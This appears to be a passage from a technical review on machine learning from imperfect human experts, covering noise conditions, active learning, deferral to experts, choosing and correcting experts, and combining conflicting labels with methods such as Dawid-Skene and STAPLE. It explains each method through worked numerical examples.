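**Noise that rises towards the boundary.** Bounded noise is too strict for blurry images and ambiguous text, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, point out. The Tsybakov condition allows some labels to be close to a coin toss, as long as such cases are rare. For any distance t from one half, it requires that

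share of cases whose chance of a positive label is within t of 1/2 ≤ constant × t^(α/(1 − α))

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and lower values allow more near-ties. When α is 0.5, the limit is proportional to t, so if up to 10% of cases can lie within 10 points of an even split, at most 1% can lie within 1 point.

Castro and Nowak calculate what this kind of noise costs when the learner is looking for a threshold. They use a number κ to describe how quickly experts' answers become reliable as cases move away from it. When κ is 2, an image twice as far from the threshold has labels that lean twice as strongly towards the right answer. They consider this the most likely situation in practice, because small measurement errors smooth out any abrupt change. Higher values mean that answers are close to a coin toss over a wider area. Their formulas give the following increases in labels for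 a tenfold cut in excess error:

| κ | Active learning | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 10 | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |

Active learning always does better, but its advantage shrinks as the labels near the threshold become less informative. At very high values of κ, both methods need about 100 times as many labels.

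*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that Castro and Nowak's method works only if the developer knows how the noise behaves. Yan and colleagues later removed this requirement. Hanneke and Yang extended the advantage of active learning to a very broad range of rules, including the narrow bands for which it offers no advantage when the answers are perfect. Their algorithm estimates how noisy the labels are in different places and avoids asking too many questions about the noisiest cases.

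The gains also depend on whether the noise condition allows more than one best rule, as happens when the labels in some region are split exactly evenly. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that when it does, no active learner can improve on random selection in several commonly studied settings where cases are spread almost evenly.

The weakest assumption, called arbitrary noise, is that even the best available rule disagrees with some share ν of the labels, and that those disagreements can fall anywhere. Hanneke and Yang show that any active learner may then need a number of labels proportional to ν²/ε² to get within ε of that rule's error rate. A learner that selects its questions at random may need about ν/ε².

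An example shows where these figures come from. Suppose all the noise falls on the hardest 20% of images, where labels are almost evenly split, so that even the best rule disagrees with about 10% of all labels. Two rules differ only on these images, and one is better by 1 percentage point overall. Within the hard group, its lead is 5 points: it matches 52.5% of the labels, and the other rule matches 47.5%. Detecting this lead with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 labels on hard images. An active learner can ask only about those images, but just a fifth of randomly chosen images are hard, so random selection needs about 5,400 labels.

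If the hard group instead contains 60% of the images, the active learner needs about 9,700 labels and random selection about 16,000, so the advantage shrinks from a factor of five to less than two. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proves that some advantage remains for every class of rules with arbitrary noise. The proof applies to the best possible algorithm, so it does not guarantee that uncertainty sampling or any other common method will beat random selection.

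All these results compare the learner with the best rule for predicting the expert's labels, so asking more questions does not remove the expert's systematic errors.

### Experts who can say "I don't know"

A learner can find the threshold with far fewer questions if the expert may decline to answer. Yan and colleagues compare two experts who know equally little about cases near the threshold. One guesses when unsure, which can mislead the learner, while the other abstains and is never wrong.

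Suppose both experts know the answer for only 10% of images at some distance from the threshold. The one who abstains answers only those 10%, always correctly, so 29 questions give a 95% chance of at least one answer, and one answer is enough. The one who guesses is right on 55% of images, because half of the guesses on the other 90% are correct by luck. The learner needs about 270 questions to detect that small majority of correct answers with the same confidence.

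The gap widens closer to the threshold. In the simplest version of Yan and colleagues' model, the share of cases an expert knows is proportional to their distance from the threshold. At a tenth of the distance, the system needs about ten times as many questions if the expert abstains when unsure, and about a hundred times as many if the expert guesses.

Overconfident experts abstain too rarely, so they fall somewhere between the two. The table adds an expert who guesses on half of the cases where abstaining would be right:

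| Share of cases the expert knows | Always abstains when unsure | Guesses half the time when unsure | Always guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 questions | About 150 | About 270 |
| 1% | About 300 questions | About 14,000 | About 27,000 |

If experts guess instead of abstaining even half the time, the learner loses much of the benefit of abstention. In practice, doctors would probably abstain on too few hard cases, because their confidence tends to fall too little on them.

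A learner can also use abstentions to locate the threshold. Yan and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly queries the expert about cases a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the remaining range. If the expert abstains significantly more often at the halfway point than at the quarter point, the threshold is probably closer to halfway, and the algorithm discards the first quarter. It uses ordinary answers in the same way and acts on whichever gives a clear result first. If abstentions rise steeply enough towards the threshold, the algorithm can find the threshold from abstentions alone, however noisy the expert's other answers are.

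This fails if the abstention rate is flat. An expert who says "I don't know" for 68% of cases throughout the region around the threshold gives no hint of where in that region the threshold lies. The algorithm must then rely on the noisy labels and ask more questions. An overconfident expert who rarely abstains causes the same problem.

Experts may also abstain on unambiguous cases because they have blind spots, which are whole groups of cases they cannot label but someone else might find easy. In the setting Nguyen and colleagues study, every such abstention uses up part of the budget, and asking again does not help. Their algorithms therefore estimate where the expert will abstain while learning the labels, and give low priority to cases that are almost certain to go unanswered. In experiments, the algorithms did well against random selection and ordinary active learning across several patterns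 of abstention.

### Experts who work out the concept as they go

Experts sometimes discover while labelling that they have not fully decided what a label means. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues give the example of someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other". Most pages are easy, but the person may skip several pages selling basketball jerseys before deciding how to treat all of them. Huang and colleagues call the moment of decision an epiphany, and they cite an earlier study that observed it in people labelling pages about cooking, gardening and travel.

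Huang and colleagues model an expert who at first cannot answer questions about some group of cases. Each new question about that group has a probability β of causing an epiphany, after which the expert answers all such questions. The average wait is 1/β questions, so an expert with a 10% chance needs about ten questions and one with a 1% chance needs about a hundred. They prove that active learning still works, but that the number of extra questions can grow in proportion to 1/β.

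The wait matters most when the confusing group is close to the boundary the system is trying to find. In a simulated search for a threshold in the middle of a range, the number of extra questions rose almost linearly with 1/β when the expert could not at first label the cases around the threshold. When the confusing cases were further away, β made little difference because the system soon learned that it didn't need their labels.

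Huang and colleagues suggest that the system could sometimes show the expert a screenful of unlabelled cases instead of asking for a label, which might help the expert settle the concept sooner. Their model assumes that experts abstain until they have settled the concept and then never change their minds. If an expert labels the first few jersey pages "basketball" and later decides that jersey pages don't count, the training set will contain contradictory labels, and an active learner will already have used the earlier ones to choose its questions.

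### Active learning against random selection

In experiments, active learning has sometimes beaten random selection and sometimes done worse. Castro and Nowak (2007) describe active methods that did very well with a few labels but often became worse than random selection as the number of labels grew. They take this as a sign that the first few labels had "side-tracked" the learners. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) tested methods designed to tolerate noise on a wide range of datasets and found that they typically beat random selection. The size of the gain depended on how carefully the researchers tuned the methods. Tuning usually requires labelled data, which a developer starting a new project does not have.

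Huang and colleagues tested active learning on pictures of handwritten digits and found a large gain in one case and none in another. The task was to tell the digit 5 from all the others, and the simulated expert initially could not label one particular digit. The researchers counted how many questions each method needed to reach an error rate of 4%. For comparison, always answering "not 5" would have given an error rate of 8.9%, and training on all 60,000 labelled images gave 2.6%.

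When the expert was unsure about 1s, which look least like 5s, active learning needed far fewer questions than random selection, whatever the chance of an epiphany. It lost this advantage when the expert was unsure about 3s, which are easy to confuse with 5s, and an epiphany was unlikely enough. When an epiphany was least likely, neither method reached the target within 13,000 questions. The number of hard cases does not explain the difference between the two digits, because each made up about 10% of the images.

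The experiment shows that whether active learning is worthwhile can depend on which questions the expert finds difficult. It probably understates the danger from real experts, because the simulated expert abstained instead of guessing. Wrong labels on the 3s could have misled the model as well as wasting questions. The experiment also used a faster approximation of the algorithm, which may not have the guarantees proved for the original.

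Developers can test for this problem by having experts label a small random sample alongside the selected cases. They can then train one model on the random sample and another on the same number of selected cases, and test both on further random cases to see whether the selection rule helps. The random sample also gives a fairer estimate of how often experts disagree on ordinary cases.

### Learners that act

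In imitation learning, a system learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's actions. Each action affects which situation comes next, so mistakes can lead the system into situations the expert would never encounter.

Sekhari and colleagues show that noisy experts make learning from recorded demonstrations much harder. They construct tasks in which the number of recordings needed doubles with each extra step, reaching about 1,000 for ten steps and a million for twenty, up to a constant factor. Part of the reason is that noisy experts rarely complete a task without a mistake. If an expert takes the best action 80% of the time at each of twenty steps, only about 1% of recordings contain no mistakes, so the recordings provide little evidence about the later steps of a good attempt.

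A system that can ask questions avoids this explosion because it can reach a situation itself and ask the expert what to do there. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm needs the expert to be reasonably sure only in situations the expert would reach by always taking their own preferred action. A driver, for example, is usually sure enough on familiar roads, even if they would be unsure in a rare emergency. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed as well as methods that ask at every step, while asking far fewer questions.

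*Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the learner may act without asking only when it can guarantee that its action is the best one. The number of questions it needs depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which earlier answers never settle the next one. The paper extends the method to imperfect experts with bounded or Tsybakov noise and shows that it asks close to the minimum number of questions. Both noise conditions assume that the expert's most likely answer is right, so they exclude an expert who usually recommends the wrong action in even one situation.

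*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the expert is right. It studies tasks in which a single mistake can cause irreparable harm, such as surgery by a robot. The system can ask a mentor what to do, and it learns only from the mentor's answers because it never observes how close an action came to disaster. The paper also assumes that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in very similar ones.

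Even with this assumption, they prove that in the general case a system must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

The mentor can be imperfect, because Plaut and colleagues measure success by the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the system's. Suppose a surgeon has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of avoiding it every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. A robot that copied the surgeon exactly would have no gap, but would still have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

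## Which expert should be asked, and when is a second opinion worth its cost?

A system should ask an expert when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee. Developers have to put the two in the same units, for example by deciding how many avoided mistakes would justify one consultation. They usually know the fee but have to estimate the reduction in error, and an overconfident expert can badly distort that estimate.

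Suppose a model is right on 80% of a certain type of chest X-ray. A radiologist claims to be right on 95% of them but is actually right on 78%. The developers consider a consultation worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

| | Radiologist's accuracy | Change from the model | Fee | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 95% | +15 points | 5 points | +10 points |
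| In reality | 78% | −2 points | 5 points | −7 points |

The radiologist would need to be right on more than 85% of these images to be worth asking. A system that relied on the claim would consult the radiologist on all of them and lose 7 points each time.

A second radiologist who is also only 78% accurate can still make consultation worthwhile. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the model and both radiologists make independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right 88.3% of the time, 8.3 points better than the model alone. Asking both radiologists about every image costs 10 points, which is more than the gain. But the second radiologist can change the vote only when the first disagrees with the model, which happens on 33% of images. Asking the second radiologist only in those cases gives the same accuracy at an average cost of 6.7 points, for a net gain of 1.6 points.

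This gain depends on the radiologists making different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the second always agrees with the first, accuracy drops to 78%, and the net result is a loss of 8.7 points.

### Estimating an expert's accuracy

Developers can estimate an expert's accuracy from test cases with known answers, from agreement with other experts or from outcomes that emerge later.

Test cases are the most direct way to estimate an expert's accuracy, but a reliable estimate requires many of them. On 100 test images, a radiologist who is right 78% of the time will usually score between 70% and 86%, so the score could fall on either side of the 85% needed in the example. Reducing the margin of error to 7 percentage points requires about 135 images. Because accuracy varies with the type of case, developers may need that many for each type.

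The rate at which experts agree can be used to estimate their accuracy even when the right answers are unknown. If two equally accurate experts make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement on 66% of images therefore implies an accuracy of about 78%. Shared errors make this estimate too high, and two experts who make all the same mistakes would appear perfect. More elaborate methods estimate the right answers and each expert's accuracy together, but shared errors can make those estimates wrong too.

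Later outcomes, such as biopsies, avoid this problem, but they may take years to arrive, and doctors collect them for only some patients.

A system can also estimate experts' accuracy while it is learning its main task. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates how accurate each source is while choosing which cases to label. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) do something similar for systems that learn by trial and error. Several human trainers say whether an action was right or wrong, and the method estimates each trainer's reliability as their feedback arrives.

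The method builds on an earlier algorithm called Advise, which had a single trainer of known reliability. If that trainer is right with probability C and has approved an action k more times than they have rejected it, Advise multiplies the action's weight by

(C / (1 − C))^k

Two net approvals multiply the weight by 16 if the trainer is right 80% of the time, leave it unchanged if the trainer is guessing, and divide it by 16 if the trainer is right only 20% of the time. So even a hostile trainer is useful once the system has a good estimate of C, the probability that the trainer is right.

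Erskine and colleagues' system requests feedback only on the actions whose value is most uncertain, to save the trainers' time. Focusing on these actions sped up learning in most of the tests, which included simple games and a simulation of blood-glucose control. But the researchers simulated the trainers and gave each a single reliability, whereas real experts are more reliable on some cases than others.

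### Choosing the expert and the case together

Ordinary active learning chooses a case and sends it to the expert. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) point out in *Proactive learning* that this assumes there is only one expert, who is never wrong, always answers and always charges the same. Their method drops all four assumptions and chooses the case and the expert together to get the most value from a fixed budget. On several datasets, it usually did better than relying on a single imperfect expert.

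The best expert can depend on the case. Suppose a right label is worth 10 units on a borderline image and 4 on an easy one, and a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good. A resident charges 1 unit and a specialist 3:

| | Accuracy | Expected value of the label | Value minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, borderline image | 60% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Specialist, borderline image | 90% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
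| Resident, easy image | 95% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Specialist, easy image | 98% | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The specialist should label the borderline images, and the resident should label the easy ones. A system that always picked the cheaper person, or always picked the more accurate one, would do worse.

Developers rarely know in advance which cases the resident will get wrong. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) train a second model to predict when the resident's answer would differ from the physician's. When the main system needs a label, it sends the case to the physician if the second model predicts a difference, and otherwise to the resident.

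If the second model predicts a difference where there is none, it wastes one physician's fee. Missing a real difference is worse, because the resident might call a whole group of faint pneumonias "clear", and buying more labels from the resident would only repeat the error. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore limit how many real differences the second model can miss and, within that limit, make it send as few cases to the physician as possible.

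They also train the second model only on cases where the main system is still uncertain, since the system won't request labels for the others. If these cases make up a tenth of all images, the second model needs roughly a tenth as many training labels. The method saves money when the resident often agrees with the physician on cases near the boundary, but in the worst case it saves nothing. It also always treats the physician's answer as correct.

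### A new label or a second one?

Developers can pay an expert either to label a new image or to check an old label. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that the better choice depends partly on what a new image costs.

Suppose each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority vote of three lowers this to 21.6%. When errors are random and occur at rate r, the number of images needed grows with 1/(1 − 2r)². This factor is 6.25 with one label per image and 3.1 with three. Collecting three labels per image therefore halves the number of images needed but raises the total number of labels by about half.

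If images are free, labelling new ones is better than relabelling old ones. If an image costs more to get than to label once, as it might for a rare disease, collecting three labels per image is cheaper overall. Asking for the third label only when the first two differ reduces the average from 3 labels per image to 2.4, which makes relabelling cheaper once an image costs more than about 40% as much as a label.

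Developers can do better by choosing which labels to check. Active label cleaning, a method tested on medical images, starts with labels that are probably wrong and easy to correct. An obvious pneumonia labelled "clear" would come before a faint shadow on which three more radiologists might still disagree. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* describes a related system that keeps a running estimate of whether the labels it has bought are correct, and uses that estimate to decide which expert to pay next.

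### Asking for rankings

Experts can also give more information in a single answer. If an expert ranks four images from least to most suspicious and marks where the positive ones begin, there are 120 possible answers instead of two. Rankings also avoid some disagreements, because two radiologists with different thresholds for reporting pneumonia may still rank the images in the same order.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared three types of question for teaching a model whether words are positive or negative. They timed online participants answering the questions, then used simulated answers to estimate how many questions the model needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the total time:

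| Question | Questions needed | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones begin | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%, slightly less than picking one word did. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then chose questions by how much information they would give per second. With their timings, the best choice was to rank ten words at once, and this approach cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

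These savings may not carry over to medical images. Most people can take in ten words at a glance, but a radiologist would have to read ten X-rays. The researchers also assume that earlier questions do not affect later answers, and note that fatigue could make this false.

### Learning to defer with several experts

A system that can defer to several experts must decide when to defer and to whom. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the usual training methods, adding an expert often makes the system perform worse, even though it could in principle ignore the new expert.

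These methods add each expert as an option to the model's list of possible labels. For each training image, they raise the scores of the right label and of every expert who got the image right. The right label's share of the total shrinks as the number of experts grows.

Suppose that for some type of image the most likely label is right 70% of the time and the runner-up 20%, and that each expert is right on 80% of these images. The shares that the model learns are:

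| Number of experts | Most likely label | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 1 | 39% | 11% | 28 points |
| 8 | 9% | 3% | 7 points |

The most likely label is still ahead, but its smaller lead is harder to learn from a limited number of images. The model's own answers get worse, and the whole system's answers may too.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, raises the score of only one expert per image. It picks the expert the model currently scores highest among those who were right about the image. In the example, this keeps the gap at 25 points or more, however many experts there are. Picking the highest-scoring expert before checking who was right would also keep the gap wide, but the training objective would then jump whenever a different expert scored highest, and standard training methods need an objective that changes smoothly.

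The researchers tested both approaches on pictures that included many dog breeds, with simulated experts each specialising in a few breeds. Going from 4 to 20 experts raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with a standard method, but lowered it slightly with PiCCE, from 42.1% to 41.3%. On MiceBone, a collection with real annotators, going from two to eight annotators raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the standard method and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, another collection, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4% with the standard method and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE. A second version of PiCCE did improve as annotators were added.

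Developers can avoid this training. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) starts with an existing model and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's output into a set of plausible labels. Developers choose how often, on average, the set must contain the right label. If the set has only one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it asks the expert who has been best at telling the labels in the set apart. For an image that could be a mole or a melanoma, a dermatologist who is right on 90% of such cases is a better choice than one who is more accurate overall but right on only 70% of them.

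On a collection of skin-lesion images with nine simulated experts, Bary and colleagues' method was right on 89.6–90.8% of images, depending on the model. The best trained alternative scored 89.2–90.2%. Their method needed 840 labels from each expert instead of 8,000, and it can add or remove experts without retraining. But it sent 32–39% of images to an expert, compared with 7–15% for the alternative. It also assumes that an expert is equally good at all images with the same diagnosis, although thin melanomas are much harder to diagnose than thick ones.

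Small tests also make the top-scoring expert seem more accurate than they are. The method rated each expert on only 20 images per diagnosis, or at most 40 for a choice between two diagnoses. If nine experts are all 80% accurate, the highest score on a 40-image test will average about 89%. A system that relied on this score, or on an overconfident expert's claim, would overestimate the value of asking.

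### When experts are busy

Experts have limited time, so each case sent to an expert can delay others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add this delay to the cost of asking. Their system has a language model answer each question several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. It defers to an expert when the expected cost of a model error exceeds the expert's fee plus the cost of the added delay.

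For example, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 points and the model is 80% accurate, so accepting its answer carries an average penalty of 20 points. Deferring adds a fee of 5 points, each waiting case adds half a point per round, and experts finish a case every two rounds on average. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of b cases raises the total waiting penalty by b + 1 points. The system should therefore defer when the queue is empty, because deferring adds only 6 points, and accept the model's answer when 20 cases are waiting, because deferring would add 26.

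The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it can check an answer only by deferring the case. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level, there is a 22% chance that its first three answers at that level are all right. A system that relied on those three answers alone would estimate an accuracy of 100% and stop deferring such cases, so it would get no more data to correct the estimate.

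Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. In a run of 10,000 rounds, three right answers out of three give a lower estimate of 2%. Thirty out of thirty give 68%, and a hundred out of a hundred give 89%. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence that it can stop, unless the queue is too long to justify asking.

Their method assumes that experts are always right. Suppose the experts are right on 78% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 80%, with independent errors. The experts' answers will match the model's only 67% of the time, so the method will treat the model as 67% accurate and the experts as perfect. It will then pay experts to replace the model's answers with slightly less accurate ones.

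### Correcting a biased expert

An expert who is often wrong can still be worth asking if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions follow daily changes in temperature well but are always too high. Most deferral systems use an expert's answer as it stands, so they would avoid this forecaster. The paper's system learns to correct the answer before using it.

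They measure error by its square, which on average equals the bias squared plus the variance of the remaining errors. Suppose the forecaster is 3 degrees too high on average, and the remaining errors have a variance of 1. The system's own free prediction has a mean squared error of 4, and the fee is 1:

| | Bias squared | Variance | Fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's own prediction | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
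| Forecaster, uncorrected | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Forecaster, corrected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the correction, the system should never ask. With it, each question saves 2 points.

The difficulty is that the system has to buy answers to learn the correction. Suppose it subtracts the forecaster's average past error. The first answer is uncorrected and costs 11 on average. The second costs 3, because an estimate of the bias from a single answer is imprecise, and the third costs 2.5. The average cost per question so far falls slowly:

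| Questions asked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost so far | 11.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The forecaster has been worth asking since the second question, but the average cost does not fall below 4 until the sixth. A system that judges the forecaster by past costs may stop asking before then. It would then get no more answers to improve the correction with, so the forecaster would continue to look too expensive.

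Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm instead estimates how accurate the expert's answers will be once the system has learned the best correction. It learns one correction from the expert's own answers and another from all the experts' answers, which helps when an expert is new. It then combines the two according to how well each has worked for that expert.

The algorithm starts with the expected error of its own prediction and subtracts the fee and the error it expects to remain after the expert's correction. It adds a bonus that is larger when it has little evidence about the expert. If the total is positive, it asks the expert. It gives less weight to losses from questions it asked when it was very uncertain, so a few bad early results have less influence.

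The correction formula is fixed before the expert answers, but the size of the correction can depend on the answer. The researchers use a cubic formula based on how far the expert's answer is from the system's own prediction. It can remove a constant bias and shrink the answers of someone who exaggerates every change.

If the best correction follows a fixed formula and the risks fit a linear model, the total extra loss from learning grows no faster than about √T × log T over T rounds, so the average per round tends towards zero.

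In tests on one artificial and three weather datasets, the method cost 2–7% less than the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers without correcting them. Most of this gain seems to come from the correction, because a simpler query rule with the same correction did as well on three of the four datasets. The experts were simulated sensors and computer models, so the study doesn't show how stable people's biases are.

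The same idea applies to yes-or-no answers, such as those from the reader who misses 30% of pneumonias and reports pneumonia in 5% of clear images. If pneumonia was 50% likely before the reading, a positive answer raises the probability to 93%, but a negative one lowers it only to 24%. A system given these error rates can act on the reader's positive answers and refer the negative ones to another expert.

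### Changing experts and missing outcomes

Most of these methods assume that an expert's accuracy or bias is stable, so a correction can become harmful if the expert changes. If the forecaster notices and fixes the bias, a system that still subtracts 3 degrees will predict 3 degrees too low, and the squared error will rise from 1 to 10.

Accuracy can also change within a day, as with the radiologists whose accuracy on cancer-free mammograms fell from about 83% to 72% over the morning. If a model correctly cleared 77% of those mammograms and asking the radiologists were free, it would be worth asking them only early in the day.

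Using only an expert's recent answers helps an accuracy estimate keep up with changes, but makes it less precise. If an expert is right 78% of the time, an estimate from their last 50 answers has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 5-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to drift. The system gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to keep learning about the others. Its average shortfall against the best single rule for the whole period is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases, so a tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as many cases.

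The methods also differ in how much of the truth they need to see:

| Method | What the system finds out |
|---|---|
| Montreuil and colleagues | The true outcome of every case, even when it does not ask |
| Dang and colleagues | Whether the answer it chose was right |
| Saketos and colleagues | The expert's answer, which counts as the truth, for deferred cases only |
| Zhang and Chaudhuri | The physician's answer, which counts as the truth, when it pays for one |

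Tomorrow's temperature will be known by tomorrow night whatever the forecast was, but medicine seldom provides such complete feedback. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that asking an expert does not change the outcome, but a radiologist's answer may lead to treatment that changes it. In *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Yan, Fung and colleagues consider problems that may have no true answer.

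Even when medical outcomes arrive, they can be misleading about an expert's accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a radiologist sends 70 of them for a biopsy, along with 20 healthy patients. The biopsies show that 78% of the radiologist's positive calls were right, but they don't reveal the 30 missed cancers. A system that learned only from biopsies would rate a second radiologist just as highly if that radiologist missed 60 cancers and raised 11 false alarms. To tell the two apart, developers need to follow up some of the patients each radiologist cleared.

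## How can conflicting answers be combined into one label?

Most training methods need one label per image, so developers have to settle cases where experts disagree. They can count votes, weight some experts' votes more heavily, or ask the experts to discuss the image. Counting votes takes little effort, but it gives the wrong label when most experts make the same mistake. Some of the alternatives can correct a mistaken majority, but they need more information or more of the experts' time.

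### Majority vote

A majority vote becomes more reliable as more experts take part, provided that each is right more than half the time and they make independent errors. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each expert is right less than half the time, adding experts makes the vote worse. For yes-or-no questions, the vote is right this often:

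| Accuracy of each expert | One expert | Three | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Experts can be accurate on average and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the images and 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a misleading feature, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven such experts would be right 97% of the time. Here the vote is right only about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong on the misleading images.

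A majority vote also gives every expert equal weight and doesn't account for how common the disease is. When there are several grades, it can make the extreme ones rarer, as it may have done with the Glasgow consultants' grades.

### Estimating each expert's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate experts' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method describes each expert by how often they give each answer for each true condition. For a yes-or-no question, this takes two numbers, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the expert calls positive) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the expert calls negative).

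Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and three readers disagree about one patient's scan:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answer | Chance of this answer with the disease | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | Negative | 10% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 95% | Positive | 60% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 60% | Positive | 60% | 40% |

The majority answer is "positive". To find the probability of disease, multiply the prevalence by the chance of each answer, once assuming that the patient has the disease and once assuming that the patient does not:

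with the disease: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072

without the disease: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0144

probability of disease = 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0144) = 1/3

The better label is therefore "negative". C's vote is weak evidence, because C gives a positive answer only 1.5 times as often for diseased patients as for healthy ones. B's positive answer is strong evidence, but A's negative answer and the low prevalence outweigh it. In a clinic where 40% of patients had the disease, the same three answers would put the probability of disease at 57%, and the better label would be "positive".

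The calculation requires the readers' error rates, but estimating those rates seems to require the right labels. Dawid and Skene get around this with a loop called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each expert's error rates as if those labels were right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every case.
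4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Documentation from the data-labelling company Toloka describes the same alternation between estimating labels and estimating error rates. After the first round, the labels are probabilities, so a case can count partly towards each answer. The patient in the example would count as one-third of a diseased case and two-thirds of a healthy one, so Reader A's negative answer would add one-third of a miss and two-thirds of a correct answer to A's record.

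Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it needs plenty of data. On a five-point scale, each expert has 20 error rates, which would be hard to estimate from a set as small as the Glasgow consultants' 60 records. The method must also assume that experts are generally better than chance. Otherwise, it could swap every "positive" and "negative" label, treat good experts as bad ones, and fit the answers equally well.

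### When experts share errors

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that experts' answers are independent of one another once the true condition is known. If some experts share errors, the method can give most weight to the wrong group.

Suppose five radiologists label images for which "yes" and "no" are equally common. Two work independently and are right 90% of the time. The other three trained together, always give the same answer as one another, and are right 70% of the time. Majority voting always follows the three, so the loop starts with their answers as the labels. It then estimates:

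| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who always agree | 70% | 100% |
| Each of the two independent radiologists | 90% | 66% |

With these estimates, the three radiologists' answers again become the labels, so the loop stops. The final labels are right only 70% of the time. If the developer had known to count the three as a single voter, a majority vote would have been right 93.6% of the time.

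Adding more images does not help, because the three experts would agree on those too. Few groups of experts agree this completely, but a milder form of the problem can arise when readers trained in the same department or saw the same software's predictions.

A small set of images with known answers can reveal the problem. On 50 images with biopsy results, the three would be right about 35 times and each of the others about 45 times. In *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020) recommend using such a set to estimate error rates. They also suggest paying an expert to check the most informative cases, because voting and other ways of combining labels can fail on difficult cases where most people are wrong.

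### Combining outlines

STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) applies a similar method to outlines of tumours or organs. It treats each pixel as either inside or outside the structure, and alternates between estimating the probability that each pixel is inside and estimating each expert's sensitivity and specificity. It can also use information about where the structure usually lies and favour smooth regions over scattered pixels.

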